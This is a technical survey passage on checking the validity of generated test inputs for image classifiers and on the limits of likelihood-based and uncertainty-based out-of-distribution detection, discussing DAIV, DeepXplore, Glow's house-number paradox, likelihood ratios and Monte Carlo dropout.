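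SelfOracle was also designed for a different job, which is to monitor a moving car and warn when the road images become unfamiliar, so that a person or a backup system can take over. Stocco and Calzana tried it in 72 simulations, most of them with darkness, rain, snow or fog that the driving networks had not been trained for. At the 5% setting, it warned of 77% of crashes and departures from the road, with false alarms in about 12% of the safe windows. At the 1% setting, it warned of 56%, with 5% false alarms. A monitor should give a warning in heavy rain at night, but the same program used as a test filter would discard the rainy image, which a tester of the whole car would want to keep.

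### What DAIV found in three generators

Dola and colleagues (2021) used DAIV to check the test inputs generated by DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. DeepConcolic runs the network on a concrete input and uses symbolic execution to find another input that increases coverage. Symbolic execution represents the computation as constraints on an unknown input.

Dola and colleagues tested eight networks, four trained on MNIST and four on SVHN. They avoided datasets such as CIFAR-10 because density models trained on them can score images from outside the dataset higher than images from within it. The networks ranged in size from LeNet-1, with 52 neurons, to VGG19, with 28,884. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 randomly chosen seeds per dataset, while DeepConcolic started from a single seed with a limit of 12 hours.

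DAIV separated the original collections well. On MNIST, its F-measure was 0.99, and it wrongly rejected 0.3% of the real test digits and accepted 1.4% of the clothing images. On SVHN, its F-measure was 0.94, and it wrongly rejected 2.4% of the house numbers and accepted 6.2% of the CIFAR-10 images.

DAIV rejected 42% of the generated tests on average, but the results varied enormously:

- DeepConcolic: every test, for all eight networks.
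- DLFuzz: 36% to 46% for three MNIST networks and under 1% for the fourth, and 9% to 20% for the SVHN networks.
- DeepXplore on MNIST, with a patch of random pixels: over 90% for all four networks.
- DeepXplore on MNIST, with a uniform change of brightness: 94% for LeNet-1, 63% for LeNet-5, and under 1% for the other two networks.
- DeepXplore on MNIST, with small altered squares: under 1%.

DeepXplore's brightness changes were checked with the same validator in all four cases, yet the share of rejected tests ranged from almost none to almost all. DeepXplore follows the gradients of the network it is testing and stops when it finds an error, so a different network can lead it to very different images. An average such as 42% is therefore a poor guide to what a generator will do with a new network. DeepConcolic's total failure is also based on only one seed per run, so it is hard to know how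 far the result generalises.

### Coverage from rejected tests

In the same study, Dola and colleagues compared the coverage of accepted and rejected tests on four measures to see whether rejected tests make a test set look more thorough. Two were neuron coverage and the finer measure from Berend's experiment, here with 100 sections per neuron. The other two, neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage, count outputs outside the range seen on the training data. One might expect unfamiliar inputs to do well on these last two, since both reward unusual activations by design.

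Rejected tests matched or exceeded accepted tests in 72% of the comparisons. That figure appears to include DeepConcolic, which had no accepted tests, so its rejected tests could not score lower. Without DeepConcolic, rejected tests matched or exceeded accepted ones in 38 of the 64 comparisons in the published tables (59%), including five ties at zero. The count was 27 of 32 for DeepXplore and 11 of 32 for DLFuzz.

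The number of tests also matters here, because adding tests can't lower coverage. The LeNet-1 experiment described earlier is fairer because it used equal numbers of accepted and rejected tests. In that experiment, neuron coverage rose from 0.692 to 0.808 with DeepXplore, but DLFuzz's rejected tests left it at 0.462.

On three of the four SVHN networks, adding rejected tests barely changed neuron coverage. On ALL-CNN-A, DeepXplore's tests reached 44.4% neuron coverage with or without the rejected ones, but adding them raised the finer measure from 30.7% to 46.8%. Rejected tests can therefore inflate coverage, but how much depends on the generator, the network and the measure.

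Dola's later work, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (2023), describes a coverage measure called IDC. IDC first removes unfamiliar inputs with an out-of-distribution detector, then counts the combinations of learned features that appear in the remaining tests. Rejected inputs therefore add no coverage, but the result depends on the detector.

### Putting the density model into the search

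Filtering afterwards wastes the time spent on generating rejected tests. Dola and colleagues therefore added the VAE's score to the goal of the search itself:

$$\text{obj}(x) = \text{obj}_1(x) + \lambda\, p_\theta(x \mid \mu_{\hat{x}}, \sigma_{\hat{x}}).$$

Here $\text{obj}_1$ is the original objective of the generator, DeepXplore. The second term is the density that the decoder assigns to the current image, using the pixel means and standard deviations it has just produced. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search is plain DeepXplore when $\lambda = 0$. A very large $\lambda$ would mostly make the image easier to reconstruct, whether or not the network makes an error on it.

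At each step, the program computes how the combined goal changes with each pixel and adjusts the image slightly to increase that goal. If the new image causes an error and its reconstruction probability is at or above the cut-off, the program saves the image and goes on to the next seed. Otherwise it continues, for at most 30 steps.

Dola and colleagues ran both versions on 200 seeds per dataset. They tried a range of values for $\lambda$ to find the best one and left DeepXplore's own weights fixed. To make the comparison fair, they also gave plain DeepXplore the validity check, so it too continued until it found an accepted test or ran out of steps. The averages over three runs were:

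| Network | Accepted tests, plain DeepXplore | Accepted tests, with the density term |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | 1 | 29 |
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | 3 | 54 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 3 | 56 |
| Custom network (MNIST) | 29 | 52 |
| ALL-CNN-A (SVHN) | 12 | 17 |
| ALL-CNN-B (SVHN) | 9 | 20 |
| ALL-CNN-C (SVHN) | 11 | 21 |
| VGG19 (SVHN) | 53 | 83 |

Dola and colleagues report that adding the density term to DeepXplore produced 5.6 times as many accepted tests for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for SVHN. Most of the MNIST gain comes from three networks on which plain DeepXplore found almost no accepted tests. On the custom network, where plain DeepXplore already worked fairly well, the density term increased the number by a factor of 1.8. Neuron coverage was at least as high with the term as without it on all eight networks. The average time per accepted test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7, although the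 full runs took longer on all the SVHN networks.

These results show that the density term helps the search find images that score above the VAE's cut-off. They don't show that the tests are better in any other sense, because the same VAE supplies both the density term and the validity check. The claim that the method generates only valid tests is true by construction, since the program discards any image below the cut-off.

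The search could also find images that the VAE scores highly but that look no more like digits. It follows gradients to raise the VAE's score, and attackers use the same method to make adversarial examples for other neural networks. Testing for this would take a separate check that played no part in the search, such as human assessment or another density model. Dola and colleagues did use another density model, but only to check the tests from the three original generators.

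### When validators disagree

That other model was PixelCNN++. It treats an image as a sequence of pixels and predicts each one from those before it, so the density of the whole image is a product:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

Unlike a VAE, it gives this density directly instead of a lower bound. Dola and colleagues set its cut-off in the same way, with the same anomaly sets. Its F-measure was 0.99 on digits against clothing, the same as the VAE's, and 0.92 on house numbers against CIFAR-10, compared with the VAE's 0.94.

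The two models often disagreed on generated tests. PixelCNN++ rejected every DLFuzz test on MNIST, while the VAE rejected under 1% of those for the custom network. On SVHN, PixelCNN++ rejected over 60% of the DLFuzz tests, compared with the VAE's 9% to 20%. But it rejected a smaller share of DeepXplore's tests than the VAE did. Both models rejected all of DeepConcolic's tests.

Dola and colleagues conclude that all three generators produce invalid tests under either density model, but that the number depends on the model used. This dependence is the more important finding for anyone who wants to use such a validator, because on the custom network DLFuzz looks almost perfect under one model and useless under the other.

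The matching F-measures don't reflect this because they measure only how well each model separates digits from clothing, which is an easy task. A digit with faint noise is much closer to the training data than clothing is, and its score may fall in the gap between the two collections' scores, like that of the altered 5 in the worked example. Two models can rank such images quite differently and still separate digits from clothing equally well.

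Changing the cut-off rule can have a similar effect. Riccio and Tonella ran DAIV and SelfOracle on DeepXplore's SVHN images, using VAEs with very similar architectures. DAIV accepted 51% of the images and SelfOracle accepted 99%. They had set SelfOracle's false-alarm rate to 0.01%, a very permissive setting that would put the cut-off in the driving example above at about 0.086, more than twice the mean error. Riccio and Tonella attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in the two VAEs' training. They add that DAIV classed about half of the images as more likely to belong to CIFAR-10, its anomaly set. The comparison doesn't isolate the cut-off rule, because the two VAEs also had different training goals and final layers.

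The validators can also be wrong when they agree. On ImageNet, with celebrity faces as DAIV's anomaly set, both accepted all 80 images from four generators, including SINVAD's patchworks of texture. According to Riccio and Tonella, a VAE trained on such varied photographs learns so many small features that it can rebuild almost any image from them. The same problem made An and Cho's VAE accept 1s, but here it makes the validator useless.

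A tester could choose the cut-off by asking people to label some of the altered images. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) extends this approach by combining several image measures, including a VAE's reconstruction error, with active learning, in which a program selects the images for people to label. This combination significantly outperformed reconstruction error alone.

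## Why high likelihood does not prove that an input belongs

An input's likelihood usually means the density a model assigns to it. Validators such as DAIV reject inputs whose density scores fall below a minimum, which works only if inputs unlike the training data score lower than inputs similar to it. In 2018, several research groups found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs of the kind they were trained on.

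### House numbers that score higher than photographs

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) mainly studies Glow, a flow model. A flow model turns an image into a vector of the same length through reversible steps, and training fits these vectors to a simple distribution such as a normal one. Because the steps are reversible, the model can compute its density for an image exactly.

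They trained Glow on one image collection and scored test images from that collection and from a different one in bits per dimension, $-\tfrac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x)$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values in the image. A lower score means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
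| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The CIFAR-10 model gives the average SVHN house number a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher than the average CIFAR-10 photograph, summed over the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 colour image. The whole distribution of SVHN scores is shifted upward, so a few outliers don't explain the gap. Any minimum likelihood that accepts most CIFAR-10 photographs will also accept the house numbers.

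The result also held for a VAE and for PixelCNN, a relative of the PixelCNN++ model described earlier. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. SVHN scored higher throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Under the CIFAR-10 model, images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this with the spread of the pixel values. If two collections have the same average image, the difference in their mean log-likelihoods is approximately

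$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{H\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\},$$

where $q$ is the foreign distribution, $p^*$ the training distribution, $\Sigma$ the covariance of the pixel values and $H$ the curvature of the model's log density at the average image. For a simplified version of Glow, the curvature is negative, as at the top of a hill. SVHN pixels vary less than CIFAR-10 pixels in all three colour channels, so the right-hand side is positive and the house numbers should score higher. The approximation is crude, as they admit, but it led to a prediction that they could test. Pulling pixel values towards mid-grey reduces their variance, and it did raise the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

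The failure occurs in only one direction, since a model trained on SVHN doesn't assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Dola and colleagues avoided this problem by working with MNIST and SVHN. Their two validation tests, digits against clothing and house numbers against CIFAR-10, use the pairs in the table in the direction where the failure doesn't occur. Their high F-measures are therefore weak evidence that the check would reject foreign images that are plainer than the training data. A test generator can easily produce such images, for example by reducing the contrast of a house number.

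### Dense regions and typical ones

A high density doesn't mean that samples are common there. Consider 784 independent standard normal numbers, one for each pixel of an MNIST-sized image, and let the point where they are all zero stand for a uniformly grey picture. The log density at a point $x$ is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{784}{2}\log(2\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2,$$

which is highest at the centre. But the squared distance of a random sample from the centre is a sum of 784 squared standard normal numbers. This sum averages 784, with a standard deviation of about 40, so samples lie about $\sqrt{784} = 28$ from the centre and nearly always between 26 and 30.

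At a distance of 28, the log density is $784/2 = 392$ nats (natural-log units) lower than at the centre, so the centre is denser by a factor of $e^{392}$, or about $10^{170}$. Samples still almost never fall near the centre, because the region around it has so little volume. A ball of radius 14 has only $2^{-784}$, or about $10^{-236}$, of the volume of a ball of radius 28. Even if the whole smaller ball were as dense as its centre, a sample would land in it less than once in $10^{65}$ draws.

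Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjecture that image models behave in a similar way. A FashionMNIST model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tried, but nobody ever saw it generate an all-black image. Similarly, samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers. On this account, a validator should check whether an input belongs to the model's typical set, which contains the inputs whose log density is close to the average:

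$$\big|-\log p(x) - \mathbb{H}\big| \leq \epsilon, \qquad \mathbb{H} = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(X)].$$

In the normal example, this set is a thin shell about 28 from the centre. The grey picture at the centre has a log-likelihood 392 nats above the average, or about 20 standard deviations, so the check rejects it.

An input can pass this check even if the distribution would never produce it in practice. For example, the point with 28 in its first coordinate and zeros everywhere else has exactly the average log density, but it corresponds to a uniformly grey picture with one extremely bright pixel.

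### Density depends on the coordinates

Better models would not necessarily solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, consider a model that has learned the true density exactly. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes whenever a new coordinate system stretches or squeezes the space. For a reversible change of coordinates $f$,

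$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1},$$

where the last factor corrects for the change in volume around $x$.

Suppose, for example, that the brightness $x$ of a pixel lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2x$, so bright pixels are more common than dark ones. A program could store $x^2$ or $x^4$ instead without losing information, since taking a root recovers $x$.

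| Pixel | Density when stored as $x$ | Density when stored as $x^2$ | Density when stored as $x^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, $x = 0.2$ | 0.4 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Bright, $x = 0.8$ | 1.6 | 1 | 0.78 |

A validator that rejects low densities would reject the dark pixel first in the original format and the bright one first in the last format. With $x^2$, every pixel has the same density, so the validator cannot distinguish between them. The typicality check fails there too, because every input has exactly the average log density. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, a reversible change of coordinates can flatten the distribution of whole images in the same way, and another can give each image any chosen density.

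Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a detector's result should not depend on the format in which the data is stored. Validators always work on ordinary pixel values, and the argument doesn't prove that density scores fail on those. But it does mean that the scores' success rests on an extra assumption, that pixel coordinates put odd inputs in regions of low density, and the house numbers are a counterexample. Le Lan and Dinh want researchers to state such assumptions openly, since they usually don't explain their choice of coordinates.

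### Attempts to correct the score

Comparing an input's likelihood under two models may give a better score. In the Glow results, house numbers needed 2.389 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model but only 2.057 under the SVHN model, so a tester with both models could tell which dataset the pictures came from. Testers rarely have a model of the foreign data, but they can compare the input's likelihood under their own model with its likelihood under a more general one.

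Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, build this general model from the training data itself. They replace randomly chosen pixel values with other values, typically 10% to 20% of them, and train a second "background" model on the result. The damage destroys the shapes but leaves overall properties, such as how much of the picture is black. The score is

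$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the ordinary model and $p_{\theta_0}$ the background model. Whatever both models predict equally well cancels out, and a low score marks a foreign input. A change of coordinates cancels out too, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor.

Researchers usually report the results of such experiments as an AUC, the measure that An and Cho used, where random guessing gives 0.5. For a PixelCNN++ model trained on FashionMNIST, plain likelihood gave an AUC of 0.089 on MNIST digits, far worse than guessing, and the ratio raised it to 0.994. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the outside data, the ratio raised the AUC from 0.095 to 0.93.

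The method requires someone to choose how much to damage the training images. Ren and colleagues chose the amount using another foreign dataset, such as greyscale CIFAR-10, although they also reported that simulated foreign data can serve. The choice matters because damaged training images may not resemble the foreign data that turn up later. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that methods trained on perturbed inputs as stand-ins for outliers fail for some foreign datasets.

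In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) trace the paradox to the complexity of the images. They averaged the pixels in pictures of random noise over larger and larger blocks and scored the results with Glow. The likelihood rose steadily as the pictures became simpler. This bias may also help explain why An and Cho's VAE accepted 1s, the simplest digits.

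To correct for complexity, Serrà and colleagues compress each image with a lossless program such as PNG and subtract the compressed size:

$$S(x) = -\tfrac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the compressed size in bits per dimension. A high $S$ marks a foreign input. Suppose that a CIFAR-10 photograph costs 3.4 bits per dimension under the model and 4.6 when compressed, while a house number costs 2.4 and 2.9. Their scores are −1.2 and −0.5, so the house number now looks more foreign, despite its higher likelihood. This is again a likelihood ratio, with the compression program as the general model, and it needs neither a second trained network nor foreign data for tuning.

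With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUC for SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950 and for MNIST from 0.001 to 1.000. With PixelCNN++, however, it lowered the AUC for TinyImageNet, a collection of varied colour photographs, from 0.642 to 0.589. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, a newer kind of model, and proposes a similar correction.

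Nalisnick and colleagues turned the typical set into a test for a batch of $M$ inputs. They compute

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat{\mathbb{H}}\right|,$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{H}}$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training set. To set the limit, they draw many batches of the same size from held-out familiar data and take the value that 99% of those batches stay below.

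The test works well only on batches. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image ones, while flagging about 1% of batches of familiar images. For Glow trained on FashionMNIST, it flagged only 14% of two-image MNIST batches. A validator for generated inputs usually has to judge one image at a time, and faulty images can go undetected in a batch. If blur raises the likelihood of half the images and noise lowers that of the others by the same amount, the batch looks typical. For some pairs of datasets, the test fails at any practical batch size. Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR images almost the same range of likelihoods as faces, so no threshold could separate them.

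Another approach gives up pixel densities and measures distance in the features of a trained classifier, meaning the outputs of one of its last layers. In the version that Ren and colleagues tested for comparison, one fits a normal distribution to the features $\phi(x)$ of each class and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x) - \mu_c).$$

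Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features within classes. The covariance puts differences on a common scale, so for independent features, a deviation of 2 adds 16 to $d$ if the feature's standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.25 if it is 4. This distance gave an AUC of 0.942 for MNIST against FashionMNIST, better than the other existing methods in the comparison but below the likelihood ratio.

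Using features from the network under test to validate inputs is especially risky. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, fitted a density model to a classifier's features and found that errors tend to occur where the features have low probability. This was true of adversarial inputs, out-of-distribution inputs and mistakes on the ordinary test set. A validator that rejects low-probability inputs would therefore discard some of the true failures that the tester is looking for. Features from a separate network should reduce this risk, though two networks trained on similar data may share weaknesses.

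### When the foreign data are close

Experiments in which the foreign data resemble the training data are more relevant to generated tests, and here the corrected scores did much worse.

| Score | AUC on distant foreign data | AUC on close foreign data |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 (MNIST, trained on FashionMNIST) | 0.755 (new bacteria) |
| Complexity correction, Glow | 0.950 (SVHN, trained on CIFAR-10) | 0.736 (CIFAR-100) |
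| Complexity correction, PixelCNN++ | 0.929 (SVHN, trained on CIFAR-10) | 0.535 (CIFAR-100) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 (MNIST, trained on FashionMNIST) | 0.525 (new bacteria) |

CIFAR-100 contains photographs much like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The Glow figure of 0.736 probably overstates how well the method works. Serrà and colleagues compared images from other datasets with the model's training images, and by that measure even unseen CIFAR-10 images reached 0.618. Part of the apparent success therefore comes from the model scoring its training images differently from unseen ones. The typicality test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

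Ren and colleagues ran an experiment with short pieces of bacterial DNA, each 250 letters long. They trained on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested on 60 classes discovered after 2016. Plain likelihood separated the new classes from the old with an AUC of 0.626. The Mahalanobis distance did hardly better than guessing. They suggest this may be because the old and new classes are mixed together in the same family tree. New classes were easier to detect when they were genetically further from the known ones.

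All the figures in the table date from 2019, and larger pretrained networks may well do better now, so the figures are not reliable estimates of what a current detector can achieve. They show that a high AUC on distant data is a poor guide to performance on close data, so a tester who adopts a newer detector still needs to measure it on inputs like those the generator makes.

Research on detection commonly calls an input out-of-distribution when its class is missing from the training data, as in the close cases of CIFAR-100 and the new bacteria. A generated test can differ from the training data and still belong to a known class, as a 5 on a grey background does. A detector that responds only to new classes should accept this 5, while one that responds to any departure from the training data should reject it. A benchmark built on new classes doesn't measure how a validator will treat such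 an input.

### What a detector can learn without foreign examples

The repairs all face a more basic difficulty, which is that the detector learns from familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 conference paper, ask when this can succeed at all. They call detection learnable if a single training procedure $A$ satisfies

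$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \leq \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0,$$

for every situation $D$ in some set of situations. A situation consists of a familiar distribution, a foreign one and the proportions in which they mix. $S$ is a sample of $n$ familiar examples, $R_D$ is the expected loss from misclassified and undetected inputs, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains the rules that the detector can represent. With enough familiar examples, the procedure must come close to the best available rule, whatever the foreign data turn out to be.

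Fang and colleagues prove that no procedure for detecting foreign inputs can get close to the lowest possible error rate in every possible situation, because familiar and foreign data can overlap. For example, let the familiar inputs be numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let half of all future inputs be foreign. In one situation, the foreign numbers are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The best rule rejects that whole range and errs on 25% of inputs, whereas accepting it would mean erring on 50%. In another situation, the foreign numbers lie between 2 and 3, and the best rule accepts only numbers between 0 and 1 and never errs. The training data are the same in both situations, so more of them would not help. Whether a detector accepts or rejects the upper half of the familiar range, its error rate is 25 percentage points higher than necessary in one of the two situations.

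Forbidding overlap rules out this example but does not solve the problem in general. For detectors based on fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition because each pixel can take only a fixed number of values. But learnability only guarantees success as the number of examples grows without limit, so it does not guarantee that a dataset of 60,000 digits is large enough.

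The positive results hold only under narrower conditions. If there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when the possible situations and the detector's rules satisfy a compatibility condition. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can succeed when foreign images differ clearly from familiar ones in both label and style. They also advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

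Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find this line of theory too pessimistic. The definition above is uniform, so the same number of examples must suffice in every case. A non-uniform definition lets the required number depend on the case. Garov and Chaudhuri show that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, and they give algorithms for all the learnable cases. However, a tester doesn't know in advance what a generator will produce, so it may be hard to tell whether the available data are enough.

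### Reading a validator's verdict

Neither DAIV nor SelfOracle rejects an input for scoring too well, so an unnaturally plain image may pass both. A tester can check this easily by giving the validator blank images, blurred seeds and seeds with reduced contrast. If these images score better than real data, a second limit that rejects unusually good scores would help, though it would not catch the grey picture with one bright pixel.

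A search that rewards density needs the same caution. In the normal example, following the gradient of the density leads from the shell where samples lie to the centre, where there are none. The density term that Dola and colleagues added to DeepXplore may carry a similar risk, although it is not the model's full likelihood. The search could avoid this by dropping the reward once an image's score reaches the range typical of real data.

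A rejection for low likelihood also does not prove that an image is invalid. Noise makes an image harder to compress and tends to lower its likelihood, even when the digit is still readable. Before discarding a rejected image, a tester could compare its compressed size with that of its seed. If the image's compressed size is much larger, the low likelihood may reflect added complexity rather than an unreadable digit, and it is worth having a person check the image.

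## Using the tested network's own uncertainty as a check

A density model is an extra network that the tester has to train and tune. The tester could instead use the softmax shares that the classifier under test already gives to each class. If no class gets a large share, the network is uncertain, possibly because the picture is unlike anything in its training data. The tester could discard such pictures.

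Developers already use uncertainty to protect running systems. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) describes a supervisor, a component that starts a fallback when the uncertainty on an input exceeds a threshold. As with SelfOracle, the same score is less suitable for filtering tests, because a supervisor is meant to block the wrong outputs that testers are looking for.

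### Two kinds of uncertainty

As in the ultrasound example, epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what a model has learned, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself. Weiss and Tonella add that an unsuitable architecture can cause epistemic uncertainty. Only a more informative input, such as a sharper scan of a blurred digit, can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

They illustrate the difference with handwritten digits. A shape that could be a 1 or a 4 causes aleatoric uncertainty, because nobody can tell which one the writer intended. A clear 4 on a slightly disturbed background causes epistemic uncertainty if the training data had no such backgrounds. The Roman numeral IV also causes epistemic uncertainty, because it looks like none of the training digits. People can easily label both as four, so epistemic uncertainty doesn't imply that an input is unrecognisable.

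### Scores for uncertainty

Let $p_c$ be the softmax share of class $c$. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_c p_c$, where a low value means high uncertainty. Predictive entropy uses all the shares:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c.$$

It is 0 bits when one class has the whole share and $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits, when ten classes have equal shares.

Neither score separates the two kinds of uncertainty. That takes several outputs $p^{(1)}, \ldots, p^{(T)}$ for the same image, from versions of the network that all fit the training data but have different weights. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of these outputs, the mutual information is

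$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p^{(t)}).$$

The first term is the total uncertainty. The second is the average uncertainty of the individual versions, which represents the aleatoric part. Their difference measures how much the versions disagree, and researchers treat it as epistemic because more training data should make the versions agree.

Suppose that a network has to distinguish 4s from 9s, and that two versions of it give these shares to the two classes:

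| Case | Version 1 | Version 2 | Total entropy | Average entropy per version | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions disagree | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Both undecided | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Both confident | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |

When two versions of the network confidently choose different classes, their average output is (0.5, 0.5), the same as when both are undecided, so the maximum softmax probability and total entropy are also the same. Only mutual information distinguishes an unfamiliar digit, on which the versions disagree, from an ambiguous one, on which both are undecided. But when both versions confidently classify an image as a 4, none of these scores shows whether it is a clear 4 or a random texture.

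### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero, which helps to prevent overfitting. Developers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on, a method known as Monte Carlo dropout:

1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way.
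2. Pass the test image through the network $T$ times, setting a new random selection of units to zero each time.
3. Average the $T$ outputs to get the prediction.
4. Compute the mutual information, or another measure of spread, from the individual outputs.

"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" shows that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that describes a probability distribution over functions instead of a single function. Each pass through the network with dropout left on then amounts to drawing one function that is plausible given the training data. Estimating uncertainty this way needs no retraining if the developers trained the network with dropout.

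Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated how to measure a network's uncertainty using 12 images of a handwritten 1, each rotated further than the last. They passed each image 100 times through LeNet, a small digit classifier. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the two images classified as 5, the outputs varied enormously from pass to pass, so a single pass could have given a confident 5. They suggest asking a person to label such an image, which is more cautious than discarding it.

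Deep ensembles use separately trained networks in place of random passes. The method comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*:

1. Create $M$ networks with the same architecture (five by default) and give each one different random starting weights.
2. Train each network on the whole training set, in its own random order.
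3. Average their softmax outputs to get the prediction.
4. Measure how far the individual outputs differ.

Some older methods train each network on its own random resample of the data. This made the results worse, perhaps because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and showed them pictures of letters. With Monte Carlo dropout, the entropy of the predictions was close to zero for some letters, which means the network confidently classified them as digits. The entropy of the ensembles rose much faster as the number of networks increased. The ensemble agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. A validator based on disagreement would accept this picture, and so might a person who had to choose a digit.

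An ensemble doesn't quite measure the tested network's own uncertainty, since most of its members are new networks. It is also more accurate than a single network; on ImageNet, averaging five networks reduced the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%. Building an ensemble just to validate inputs requires training extra networks, and avoiding extra training was the main advantage over a density model.

### From "the network is uncertain" to "the input is invalid"

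The argument for discarding uncertain inputs can be set out in five steps:

1. A network's epistemic uncertainty is high on inputs unlike its training data and low on inputs similar to them.
2. The chosen score measures epistemic uncertainty.
3. An input with a high score is therefore probably out-of-distribution.
4. Out-of-distribution inputs are invalid tests.
5. The tester should therefore discard inputs with a high score.

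*I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) describes epistemic uncertainty as the most useful kind for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and treats such detection as the final goal of estimating it. The paper also surveys real-world vision applications and finds that most do not estimate uncertainty.

Its examples show that ordinary confidence scores can be misleading. Mask R-CNN, a widely used object detector, labelled a Japanese savoury pancake as a bowl and as a pizza, with confidences of 73% and 78%. In a photograph converted to greyscale, it labelled plates of food as people, with confidences of 77% and 81%.

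Valdenegro-Toro wants these estimates to tell users which predictions to trust. It is a separate claim that out-of-distribution inputs are invalid tests, and the 5 on a grey background is a counterexample unless "valid" just means in-distribution. Even under that definition, the rest of the argument has weaknesses.

### Confident outputs on meaningless inputs

Softmax can produce high confidence far from the training data. With two classes, the larger softmax output is $1/(1 + e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference between the two scores. Suppose $d$ grows in proportion to the distance from the class boundary. An ordinary image with $d = 2$ then gets an output of 0.88, while a strange image gets 0.99995 only because it is five times as far from the boundary. Gal and Ghahramani make the same point with a sketch of a simple classifier and argue that softmax outputs are often wrongly read as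 the model's confidence.

Estimating epistemic uncertainty is meant to correct this, but it may not be enough. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label to choose, not whether the image comes from a different distribution. Training on the known classes doesn't require the network to learn to detect such images. For example, a network trained to separate cars from trucks may confidently classify a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

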